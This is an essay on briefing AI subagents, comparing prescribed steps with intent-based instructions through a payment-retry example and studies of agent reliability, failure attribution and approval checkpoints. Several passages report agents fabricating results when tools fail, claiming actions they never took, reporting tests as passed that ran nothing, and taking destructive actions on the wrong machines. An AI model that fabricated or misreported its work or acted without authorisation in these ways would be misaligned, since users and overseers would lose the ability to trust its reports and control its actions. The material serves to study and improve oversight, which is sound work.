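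Prescribed steps make a subagent's actions more predictable because they leave it fewer choices, while clear success criteria make its results more predictable, partly because it can test its own work against them. Suppose a subagent gets the work right 80% of the time, and a test catches three quarters of its mistakes without ever rejecting good work. If it tries once more after failing the test, it gets the work right 92% of the time. In about 2% of cases it fails the test again and can report the failure, and in the remaining 6% or so it delivers bad work as finished.

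Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of predictability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They had 15 models attempt each task five times, with tasks drawn from GAIA, a set of research questions, and τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk. They scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. The score doesn't measure quality, since an agent that always fails scores 1, the maximum.

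Outcomes were inconsistent for all the models, though agents tended to choose the same types of action on each attempt, in a different order. Over two years of new models, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the more structured tasks in τ-bench make consistent behaviour easier. That would favour specifying steps, but the two benchmarks differ in other ways, and the comparison did not vary how detailed the instructions were.

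In tests, many models' success rates changed when the same instruction was rephrased. An orchestrator that writes each brief afresh therefore adds some unpredictability, whether the brief states a purpose or a procedure. For a recurring task, it could reuse wording that a developer has already tested.

### When step three is impossible

The third step of the payment brief is "Send the charge with that key." Suppose the shop sends its charges through an old in-house library that can't attach a key. The subagent could stop, rewrite the library, or send the charge without a key and move on to step four. The last choice could charge the customer twice, because step four would repeat the charge without the key's protection. The orchestrator can't tell from its list which option the subagent will choose.

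The intent-based brief leaves the method just as open, but its ban on double charges gives the subagent a reason not to resend the charge without checking first. The detailed brief would be more predictable if it told the subagent to stop and report when it can't do a step as written, but the job would then remain unfinished.

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues tested outdated instructions in the files that coding agents read at the start of each session. One file gave a command for running tests in a folder that the project's developers had since moved. Agents used the command in 78 of 80 runs. The command ran no tests, but the system reported success because the agents had piped the output through another program to shorten it. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its repair tested nothing.

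The agents generally recovered within a few tool calls, and they fixed the bug in nearly every run. Although they departed from the instructions, their results hardly changed, perhaps because a bug fix has a clear standard of success. Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run with the outdated command than with the corrected one, an increase of a third. Deleting the line didn't reduce Sonnet's calls, since it then had to work out how to run the tests, so including a correct step was useful. No agent repaired the file, so the next agent would find the same outdated command.

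The outdated command was risky because it appeared to work. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) broke tools in 2,100 runs with four models. When the system refused permission, 78% of runs ended with the agent reporting failure or giving no result, and 15% ended in a made-up answer. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38% ended in a made-up answer. One agent added up half the rows of a sales file and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

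An instruction to stop when a step fails works only if the subagent detects the failure. The orchestrator can help by stating what each important step should produce, such as "about 400 rows" or "at least one test of a dropped connection". Fallback steps may not be enough. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, a 2026 paper on self-improving agents, describes a run in which a file was missing at the first step of a procedure and the model Qwen3-32B never tried the fallbacks that followed.

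### Bias and variance

A standard formula in statistics separates consistent mistakes from erratic ones:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the average answer over many runs and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between individual answers and their average. Noise is error that no brief can remove, such as mistakes in the records the owner uses to check answers.

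Suppose the owner asks how many orders the shop lost last month, and the right answer is 100. One brief prescribes steps that mistakenly leave out telephone orders, and three runs give 88, 90 and 92. The bias is −10 and the variance is about 3, so the expected squared error of a single run is about 103. Another brief leaves the method open, and three runs give 85, 100 and 115. The bias is zero but the variance is 150, so the expected squared error of a single run is 150, which is worse than with the faulty steps.

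The comparison reverses if the orchestrator averages three answers. Averaging cuts the variance of the open brief to 50, while the error of the stepwise brief stays at about 101 because every run contains the same mistake. Correct steps reduce variance without adding bias, but if a step is wrong, subagents that would have made erratic errors may all make the same one. Agreement between subagents that received the same steps is therefore weak evidence that their answer is correct.

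### What *The Hot Mess of AI* measured

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked what share of models' error comes from variance. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each problem from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. The problems included multiple-choice science questions and real software bugs from SWE-bench. For each attempt at a bug, they recorded which tests the code passed and measured the squared distance from passing them all. For multiple choice, they used an equivalent formula for probabilities.

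"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and is unrelated to coherence between subagents. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction. It rose as the models reasoned longer and took more actions.

Harder problems take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues also split attempts at the same problem at the median length. The longer attempts had a clearly higher share of variance, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models had a lower share of variance on easy questions and a somewhat higher share on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

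RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure how much error there is. A model that is almost always right can have a high share, while a broken model that always gives the same answer has a share of zero. A reply on behalf of the researchers conceded that the term "incoherence" had confused readers and that some of their writing overstated the implications for AI safety. A second critic argues in *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* that even comparing long and short chains of reasoning on the same problem is inconclusive, because the question itself may allow a long chain to justify more of the possible answers, which would not be a property of the model.

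The correlation between length and variance holds despite both objections, though its cause is uncertain. The experiments also did not compare briefs or include the newest models. They are still a reason to be careful with long tasks, where wide latitude leaves many decisions open. One successful trial is poor evidence that a brief is reliable. If a brief leads to a bad result one time in ten, a developer needs about 22 trials for a 90% chance of seeing a bad result.

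Repeating the work can reduce variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. An orchestrator can do something similar with retry code by requesting several versions and keeping the one that does best in tests. It can't do this with a payment that has already gone through. For long or irreversible work, it can instead check the job partway, for example after the subagent has worked out how the shop sends charges and before it edits anything. The subagent can still use its own judgment between checks, and one odd decision is less likely to affect later work.

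### Three questions for an audit

Someone auditing a finished task might ask three things:

- Did the subagent follow the steps?
- Is the result right?
- Did the user authorize each action?

A subagent can meet any combination of three requirements: following the prescribed steps, getting the right result, and taking only authorized actions. If its brief prescribes an idempotency key and it looks up the earlier charge instead, it has departed from the steps but may still get the right result. A subagent may also produce correct retry code by altering the orders database without approval.

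Authorization is easy to confuse with procedure. The labelling rules of *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' mistakes, distinguish them with a hotel example. An agent that books a hotel when the user asked only for a comparison has acted without authority. If the user did ask for a booking and the agent doesn't confirm the final price and cancellation terms, it had the authority but skipped part of the procedure. A list of steps might reveal both mistakes, but the first calls for a firmer limit and the second for a reminder.

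Checking only the result can miss many violations. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined simulated airline and retail conversations that τ-bench had scored as successes. Depending on the model and setting, 27% to 78% of them contained a violation, such as breaking the company's policy, misstating it to the customer or claiming an action that the agent never took. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5 judged the conversations and was also one of the three models tested.

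### Whether following the steps is proof enough

A defender of detailed briefs could reply that following the brief is itself proof of good conduct. An auditor often can't judge the result, especially if harm would appear only months later. The steps may also contain lessons from past accidents, which is one reason regulated work requires exact steps. If a subagent followed an approved procedure, any remaining fault presumably lies with whoever wrote or approved it.

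This is a good argument about responsibility, but it doesn't establish that the work served its purpose. A subagent that follows all six steps of the payment brief has a record of full compliance, but the shop can still charge a customer twice. The agents that ran the outdated test command also followed their instructions, and their logs contained a successful exit status for a check that tested nothing.

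Auditors can build the same gap into their scoring. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) includes instructions for judging whether an agent kept to its plan. Under these instructions, an agent scores high for following a flawed plan perfectly and low for getting correct results by ignoring the plan. That is reasonable as long as nobody treats the adherence score as a score for the whole job. In the payment job, "ran the tests" should count as complete only if the record includes how many tests ran, what they covered and whether they passed.

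### What each style leaves on record

The two styles give an auditor different material to start from, and both need additions:

| Question | Detailed brief | Intent-based brief | What to add |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Did the subagent follow the steps? | A list to compare with its actions | No list, apart from any fixed points | A record of every tool call, and a reason for each departure |
| Is the result right? | Often no standard beyond finishing the steps | A stated result and constraints | Evidence of completion, such as test output from after the last change |
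| Did the user authorize each action? | Permission for the listed steps, if the orchestrator could grant it | Constraints, with more left to judgement | The user's original request and any approvals, with times |

Software should record the tool calls, because an agent's own account can be wrong, as the final report was in Xu and colleagues' immunization case. A system can also use these records to check each call against the user's original request while the work is in progress.

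A subagent's reasons for departing from its instructions are useful, but they are only its own account. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the reasoning a model writes before acting is also becoming weaker evidence. Auditors should therefore look for reasons they can confirm from the record, such as "The library has no field for a key," which is easy to check against the code, rather than "I judged this safer."

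Software can do part of this checking. Kaynar and colleagues first asked a model whether each answer was fabricated, and it rejected 118, including 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones. They then wrote code that looked for an answer's figures in the tools' output and recalculated totals. Together, this code and a stronger model that supervised the agent's steps raised correct results from 46% to 56% and cut fabrication from 17% to 11%. Such code could still approve the revenue total of $32,000, because the rows the agent received add up to that amount. Catching the error would require an independent figure, such as the number of rows the file should contain.

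The log should also include the brief. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected full records of 220 failed runs, including each agent's instructions and other inputs, output and tool calls. They then used a model-based investigator to find the cause of each failure. With the full record, it identified the responsible agent in 66% of cases and the exact step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs, those figures fell to 56% and 19%.

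### Finding the agent and the step

The cause of a failure is hard to find even with a complete record. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated methods identified the agent responsible for the decisive error 53.5% of the time and the step where it occurred 14.2% of the time.

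Later methods do better but still miss most of the exact steps. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace information backwards from the visible failure and ask a model whether correcting each suspect step would have prevented it. This improved on the previous best exact-step results by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points on the two parts of the 2025 dataset. *AgentSoV* (2026) reports exact-step accuracy of 37.5% and 39.3% on two other test sets. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of one test because methods already find nearly all the errors in them, which suggests that the difficulty comes largely from having several agents.

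The tests may account for some of these methods' apparent failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) reports that three experts who labeled failed runs independently disagreed about which step was at fault in up to about 60% of cases. They could reasonably disagree because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. A test that accepts only one answer can therefore mark a method wrong for naming a defensible step.

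The answer also depends on the rule for assigning responsibility. Suppose the orchestrator writes the flawed fifth step of the payment brief, one subagent implements it, and another, assigned to test for double charges, misses the fault. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the orchestrator made the decisive error because its error came first. Chen and colleagues would assign the decisive error to the tester, because the job was still recoverable until the tester missed the fault. The developer should probably fix both the brief and the test.

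No study has compared how easily investigators find errors under detailed and intent-based briefs. A detailed brief should make it easier to spot where a subagent departed from its instructions, while an intent-based one leaves more of the subagent's own decisions to reconstruct. In either case, investigators need to see the brief to determine whether the subagent disobeyed a good instruction or followed a bad one. If the log contains only the finished code, an error caused by the brief, such as a double charge, looks like the programmer's mistake.

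## Choosing how much to specify

Prescribed steps help a subagent while the plan fits the material. Once the plan stops fitting, it helps the subagent to know the purpose of the task. How much an orchestrator should specify therefore depends partly on how likely the plan is to fail.

### A break-even rule

A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off. Its numbers are invented, apart from two borrowed from the study of army officers. Suppose that:

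- *p* is the chance that the plan stops fitting;
- *s* and *u* are the success rates of a stepwise brief and an intent-based brief while the plan fits;
- *r* is the success rate of the stepwise brief once the plan has stopped fitting;
- *m* is the chance that the subagent reads the intent correctly;
- *a* is the chance that it then acts on the intent competently.

The stepwise brief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)*s* + *pr*, and the intent-based brief with probability (1 − *p*)*u* + *pma*. If *s* exceeds *u* and *ma* exceeds *r*, intent wins when

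*p* > (*s* − *u*) / ((*s* − *u*) + (*ma* − *r*))

The term *s* − *u* is what latitude costs while the plan fits, and *ma* − *r* is what it gains afterwards. With *s* = 0.95, *u* = 0.85, *r* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.9, the threshold depends on *m* as follows:

| Chance of reading the intent correctly (*m*) | Intent wins if the plan fails more often than |
| :- | :- |
| 0.80 | 16% |
| 0.53 | 27% |
| 0.34 | 49% |

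The two lower values of *m* are the rates at which company commanders matched their superior's intent in Shattuck and Woods's exercise. They fit *m* only roughly, because some of those officers failed through poor tactics, which *a* is supposed to cover. Setting *a* to 1 for these two values lowers the thresholds to 23% and 42%.

The ten-step plan from the discussion of friction would fail about 40% of the time. With *m* = 0.8, the stepwise brief would then succeed 65% of the time and the intent-based brief 80%. If having the material inspected first cuts *p* to 10%, the stepwise brief does better, at 88% to 84%. When inspection takes little effort, the orchestrator should therefore have it done before choosing a style.

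It can also raise *m* by describing the result more fully. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a payment example much like the web shop's. A user asks for a module that retries payments after a timeout, but the logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so an agent that follows the instruction literally charges customers twice.

The benchmark has 64 programming and research tasks, each with five requirements. The short version of the instructions covers at most two of them, and the agent can find the rest in the code and records. GPT-5.6 Sol met 32% of the requirements when told to treat the short instructions as complete, 49% when told to treat them as evidence of what the user needed, and 89% when given all the requirements. The three conditions ranked in the same order for seven other leading models.

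### Purpose plus default steps

A brief can state the purpose and offer steps as defaults. If the subagent follows the steps when they fit and works from the purpose when they don't, it succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)*s* + *pma*, which is higher than with either style alone. With *p* = 20% and *m* = 0.8, the stepwise brief succeeds 80% of the time, the intent-based brief 82%, and the combined brief 90%.

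The advantage shrinks if the steps crowd out the purpose, so that the subagent keeps following them after they stop fitting. Let *c* be the chance of this. The mixture then does worse than intent alone when

*c* > (1 − *p*)(*s* − *u*) / (*p*(*ma* − *r*))

With *m* = 0.8, that limit is 77% if plans fail 20% of the time, but 29% if they fail 40% of the time. Subagents can also make the opposite mistake of abandoning good steps. If plans fail 5% of the time, a subagent that does so in more than 27% of runs would do better if given only the steps.

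Crowding out does happen. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which four models repaired faults in real software. The standard plan told them to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduced the fault, repair it and check the repair. All four models repaired fewer faults without the plan. But a plan with one stage missing generally did more harm than no plan at all. Two of the models wrote a reproducing test more consistently when they had no plan than when they had a plan that omitted this stage, so the incomplete list seems to have displaced something they would have done anyway. (A third model's results are less informative, because it often failed by writing its commands in the wrong format.)

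The same experiment shows why a subagent might need to leave a step out. Each model repaired a few of the 497 faults (between 4 and 16, after repeated runs) only when it had no plan. Typically, a model following the standard plan wrote a faulty test, then kept changing its repair to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and repaired the fault, though it may have remembered some of the answers from training.

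An orchestrator could therefore write: "These steps are defaults. If one doesn't fit what you find, or would break a constraint, leave it out and record what you found and what you did instead." The orchestrator can then check the subagent's reason for leaving out a step and, if it is correct, use it to improve the next brief. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues did not test such permission, but they found that repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all four models. Repeating the purpose might reduce crowding out in the same way, though this is also untested.

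### Constraints in the user's words

A subagent that is allowed to depart from the steps should still follow the constraints, so the brief has to keep the two separate. Copying the user's constraints word for word is the simplest protection. In Sun and colleagues' office tasks, every constraint survived when the handoff carried it over directly. A light summary weakened a quarter of the constraints but didn't lead to a forbidden action. Ordinary handoffs weakened all of them, and 54% led to a forbidden action.

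The order of a brief may matter too. In one comparison, 65% of handoffs weakened the constraint when a plan or deadline came before it, and none did when the constraint came first. The constraint-first handoffs also copied the constraint directly, so order may not explain the whole difference, but putting constraints above the default steps takes no extra effort.

### Questions back to the orchestrator

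A subagent given a bad step can ask for help instead of deciding for itself how to deviate. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a subagent can pause at any point to request a different goal, more background, other tools or a larger budget. The subagent reports its progress, the requested change and the evidence for that change. The orchestrator then either ends the task or revises the brief, in which case the subagent continues with its earlier work still in context.

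Ruan and colleagues' system, by contrast, can change course only after a subagent finishes. Feng and colleagues compared the two on GAIA2, a benchmark whose circumstances can change during a task. With the same model doing the work, the system that allowed questions scored 55.5% and Ruan and colleagues' system scored 43.0%. On tasks that specifically required adapting to a change, they scored 46.9% and 24.1%. On the older GAIA questions, the gap was only about two points. Most GAIA2 category scores differ by multiples of about three points, which implies around 32 tasks per category, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

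Feng and colleagues also took tools away from subagents partway through their tasks. Subagents that could ask for help recovered 92% of the time, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. A missing tool is easy to notice, so subagents would probably recover less often from a subtly wrong brief.

They compared this with having the orchestrator step in every 5, 10 or 20 steps. More frequent intervention improved recovery but cost more, and on full tasks it could disrupt the work enough to lower overall success. When the orchestrator waited until a subagent finished or hit an error, it missed problems that produced no error. These results support letting the subagent decide when to ask.

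Subagents can also question one another. In *BusMA* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they can challenge another subagent's result or ask for an explanation without going through a manager. With DeepSeek-V3, the system averaged 68.6 on 12 sets of questions, compared with 63.8 for the best of four existing systems, though it fell short of the best competitor on three sets. The gains were larger in mathematics and knowledge retrieval, where subagents can check one another's intermediate steps, than in reading images. The systems also differ in other ways, so the ability to challenge results may not account for the whole improvement.

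### Restating the task before starting

A subagent can misread its brief without detecting the error, so it won't ask for clarification. Armies check for such misunderstandings with a backbrief, in which subordinates explain to their superior how they intend to carry out an order. An orchestrator can likewise ask a subagent to restate the purpose, the constraints and its planned approach before starting work.

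A restatement in similar words is weak evidence of understanding, since a model can paraphrase a rule that it will later misapply. The company commanders Shattuck and Woods studied had briefed their plans back to their superiors and still often missed the intent when the plan failed. A backbrief is a better test if it asks how the subagent would handle something unexpected. In the payment job, the orchestrator could ask, "What will you do if you can't tell whether the first charge succeeded?" An answer such as "Send the customer back to checkout" would expose the problem before the subagent had written any code.

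No published study seems to test this full exchange between models, but two experiments test parts of it. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), clarifying ambiguous instructions before agents operated a computer raised GPT-5's success rate from 58% to 68%, Claude's from 70% to 73% and Kimi's from 51% to 56%. Some ambiguities appeared only after an agent had started work. When a simulated user gave targeted feedback after a failure, GPT-5 reached 73% and Claude 77%. That user could see how the task was scored, which a real orchestrator usually can't.

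Liu, Liu and colleagues had agents write a plan and then carry it out without a reviewer. Two of the three models tested completed a smaller share of tasks this way (17% rather than 22%, and 22% rather than 25%), and the third did no better. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task. A backbrief may therefore help little unless the orchestrator reads it and knows enough to correct it. It should also come after the subagent has inspected the material.

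### Checkpoints before irreversible actions

The break-even rule treats all failures as equally bad, which is wrong for failures that can't be undone. Suppose the plan has failed and the subagent can either stop, for a loss of 1, or improvise. With *ma* = 0.72, improvising fails 28% of the time. If each failure means a loss of *L*, the average loss from improvising is 0.28*L*, so stopping is better whenever *L* is above about 3.6. The loss from a bad edit to a draft may be below that threshold, but the loss from deleting the shop's orders would be far above it.

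An orchestrator can leave the method open and still require approval just before such an action. The approval request should state the exact action and target, the evidence that the action is safe, and how to reverse it, if possible. Such a checkpoint would have given the user a chance to notice that GPT-5.6 Sol had picked the wrong three virtual machines.

Sun and colleagues tested an instruction to ask for human approval, using the damaged handoffs that had led to forbidden actions 85% of the time. The rate fell to zero across 128 runs. The actions were simulated and the model chose from a short list, so the instruction would probably work less reliably in real use. A model can also ignore an instruction to ask. For the most serious actions, software should enforce the approval step by comparing each pending call with the user's original request. This comparison was the more successful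 of Xu and colleagues' two remedies.

### Matching autonomy to the task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, February 2026) proposes a framework for deciding how much autonomy to give an agent. The paper distinguishes "atomic execution", in which an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from "open-ended delegation", in which the agent can break up the objective and pursue its own subgoals.

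The choice depends on the task and on how far the delegator trusts the agent. The paper lists eleven characteristics of a task: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resources, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, the amount of background needed, and how far success is a matter of taste. Several of these lead to definite recommendations:

- **Uncertainty:** Rigid checks suit stable conditions. Long or uncertain tasks need plans that can change along the way.
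- **Reversibility:** If a reversible part fails, the system can automatically give it to another agent. If an irreversible and critical part fails, the system should stop or bring in a person.
- **Verifiability:** The delegator should keep dividing a task until somebody can check the result of each part.
- **Trust:** Agents with a poor record, or none, should work under spending limits and compulsory oversight, and earn more autonomy through reliable work.

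Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to challenge a request that breaks no rule but is ambiguous in context. They warn that training to follow instructions may make current models reluctant to do so. For short, predictable tasks with little at stake, they recommend skipping most of this process, since its overhead could exceed the task's value.

The framework is a proposal without experiments, and parts of it assume a market in which unfamiliar agents bid for work. An orchestrator with its own subagents has little need for those parts. Following the framework's advice to divide a job into parts that somebody can check does not remove the need to test the whole, as Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task showed.

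The criteria can also conflict, as when a task is uncertain, which favours latitude, but also irreversible, which favours control. The paper gives no weights for settling such conflicts, but an orchestrator can often avoid them by splitting the task. One subagent investigates freely but isn't allowed to change anything, and the orchestrator then uses its findings to write tighter instructions for the irreversible action.

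### A table for choosing

The following table applies to each decision or action within a job, since one job can contain both harmless and dangerous ones.

| Feature | Leave the method open if | Prescribe it if | Useful addition |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Uncertainty | Nobody has inspected the material, or it may change | The material is known and stable | Inspect first; let the subagent ask questions |
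| Reversibility | The subagent can undo a mistake cheaply | A mistake would be permanent or very costly | Rehearse on a copy; require approval |
| Interdependence | No other part depends on the choice | Another subagent must match it | Fix the shared value and leave the rest open |
| Subagent capability | It does well alone on similar tasks | It often errs and the orchestrator knows better steps | Test both kinds of brief |
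| Legal need for a fixed procedure | No law or contract governs the method | A law or contract prescribes it | Use a script if possible; stop if a step doesn't fit |

A legal requirement overrides the other rows, because a subagent has no authority to waive it, even for a good reason. Irreversibility has the next highest priority. If an action is irreversible and uncertain, the subagent should investigate or stop, because guessing a procedure and improvising are both unsafe.

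The interdependence row follows from the partial-adaptation result, in which moderate latitude barely beat a fixed plan when two parts had to match closely. The capability row depends on the orchestrator as well as the subagent. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators of the same pool of subagents on eight kinds of task. Their average scores ranged from 25 to 50. These scores also reflect how well the models divided the work and combined the results. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that the orchestrator's steps are better than the subagent's own.

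### The payment job

The orchestrator hasn't seen the shop's code, so it should first have the subagent do a read-only inspection to find out whether the Stripe library already retries payments and whether the library can attach an idempotency key. Changes to a separate copy of the code are easy to undo, so the subagent can decide how to structure the code and space the retries. The status "payment pending" and the 24-hour limit stay fixed.

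*Give Agents Objectives With Boundaries*, a guide to briefing coding agents, gives similar advice, using a checkout fault as its example. Its bad brief is an instruction to edit a particular line, add a timeout and run one test. Its good brief is a request for a single retry after a temporary timeout, with test evidence and a requirement that retries be safe to repeat. The guide offers no measurements, but its good brief includes the intended result and the main danger, which the bad one omits.

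The table and the guide both support using the mixed brief for the payment job, with three additions. After the inspection, the orchestrator can supply default steps for attaching the key. Before the subagent edits anything, the orchestrator asks what it will do about a charge whose outcome is unknown. Before the new code handles real cards, the owner reviews a test with a dropped connection and approves the release. If a law or the shop's contract with its payment company prescribes how to handle card details, the subagent must follow those instructions rather than treat them as defaults.

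### A production database migration

Suppose the shop records the state of each order in one column of its database, and the owner wants separate columns for payment and delivery. This means migrating the production database, the live one the business depends on, and a mistake could lose orders or break the checkout. Xu and colleagues mention a lost production database among the reports that followed the July 2026 deletions.

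The orchestrator can leave the method of investigation open. It tells a subagent with read-only access the purpose and has it look for every program that uses the old column, since a list of files written in advance would probably miss some. A subagent can then write the migration script on a copy of the database, again choosing its own method. The brief should define the result exactly: every order remains, no total changes, and each old status becomes the right pair of new ones. If the script fails on the copy, the subagent discards the copy and starts again.

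The live run needs a fixed order, because deleting the old column before the shop's code stops using it would break the checkout. *Give Agents Objectives With Boundaries* also reserves exact procedures for compliance work, production commands, the order of a migration and destructive operations. The procedure might be:

> 1. Make a backup and confirm that it restores on a separate server.
> 2. Add the new columns and keep the old one.
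> 3. Copy the data, including orders that arrive during the copying.
> 4. Compare the number of orders, their totals and their statuses with the originals.
> 5. Get the owner's approval, then switch the shop's code to the new columns.
> 6. Keep the old column until the owner separately approves its deletion.
>
> If any check fails, stop and report it. Do not attempt a repair.

A script should run the database commands. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* gives the same advice for any file or command action that should run identically every time. A subagent can still read the results and look for trouble, so its brief should state the purpose as well as the steps. If the counts and totals pass the listed checks but hundreds of unpaid orders now appear as ready for delivery, a subagent that knows what the columns are for has a reason to stop the run.
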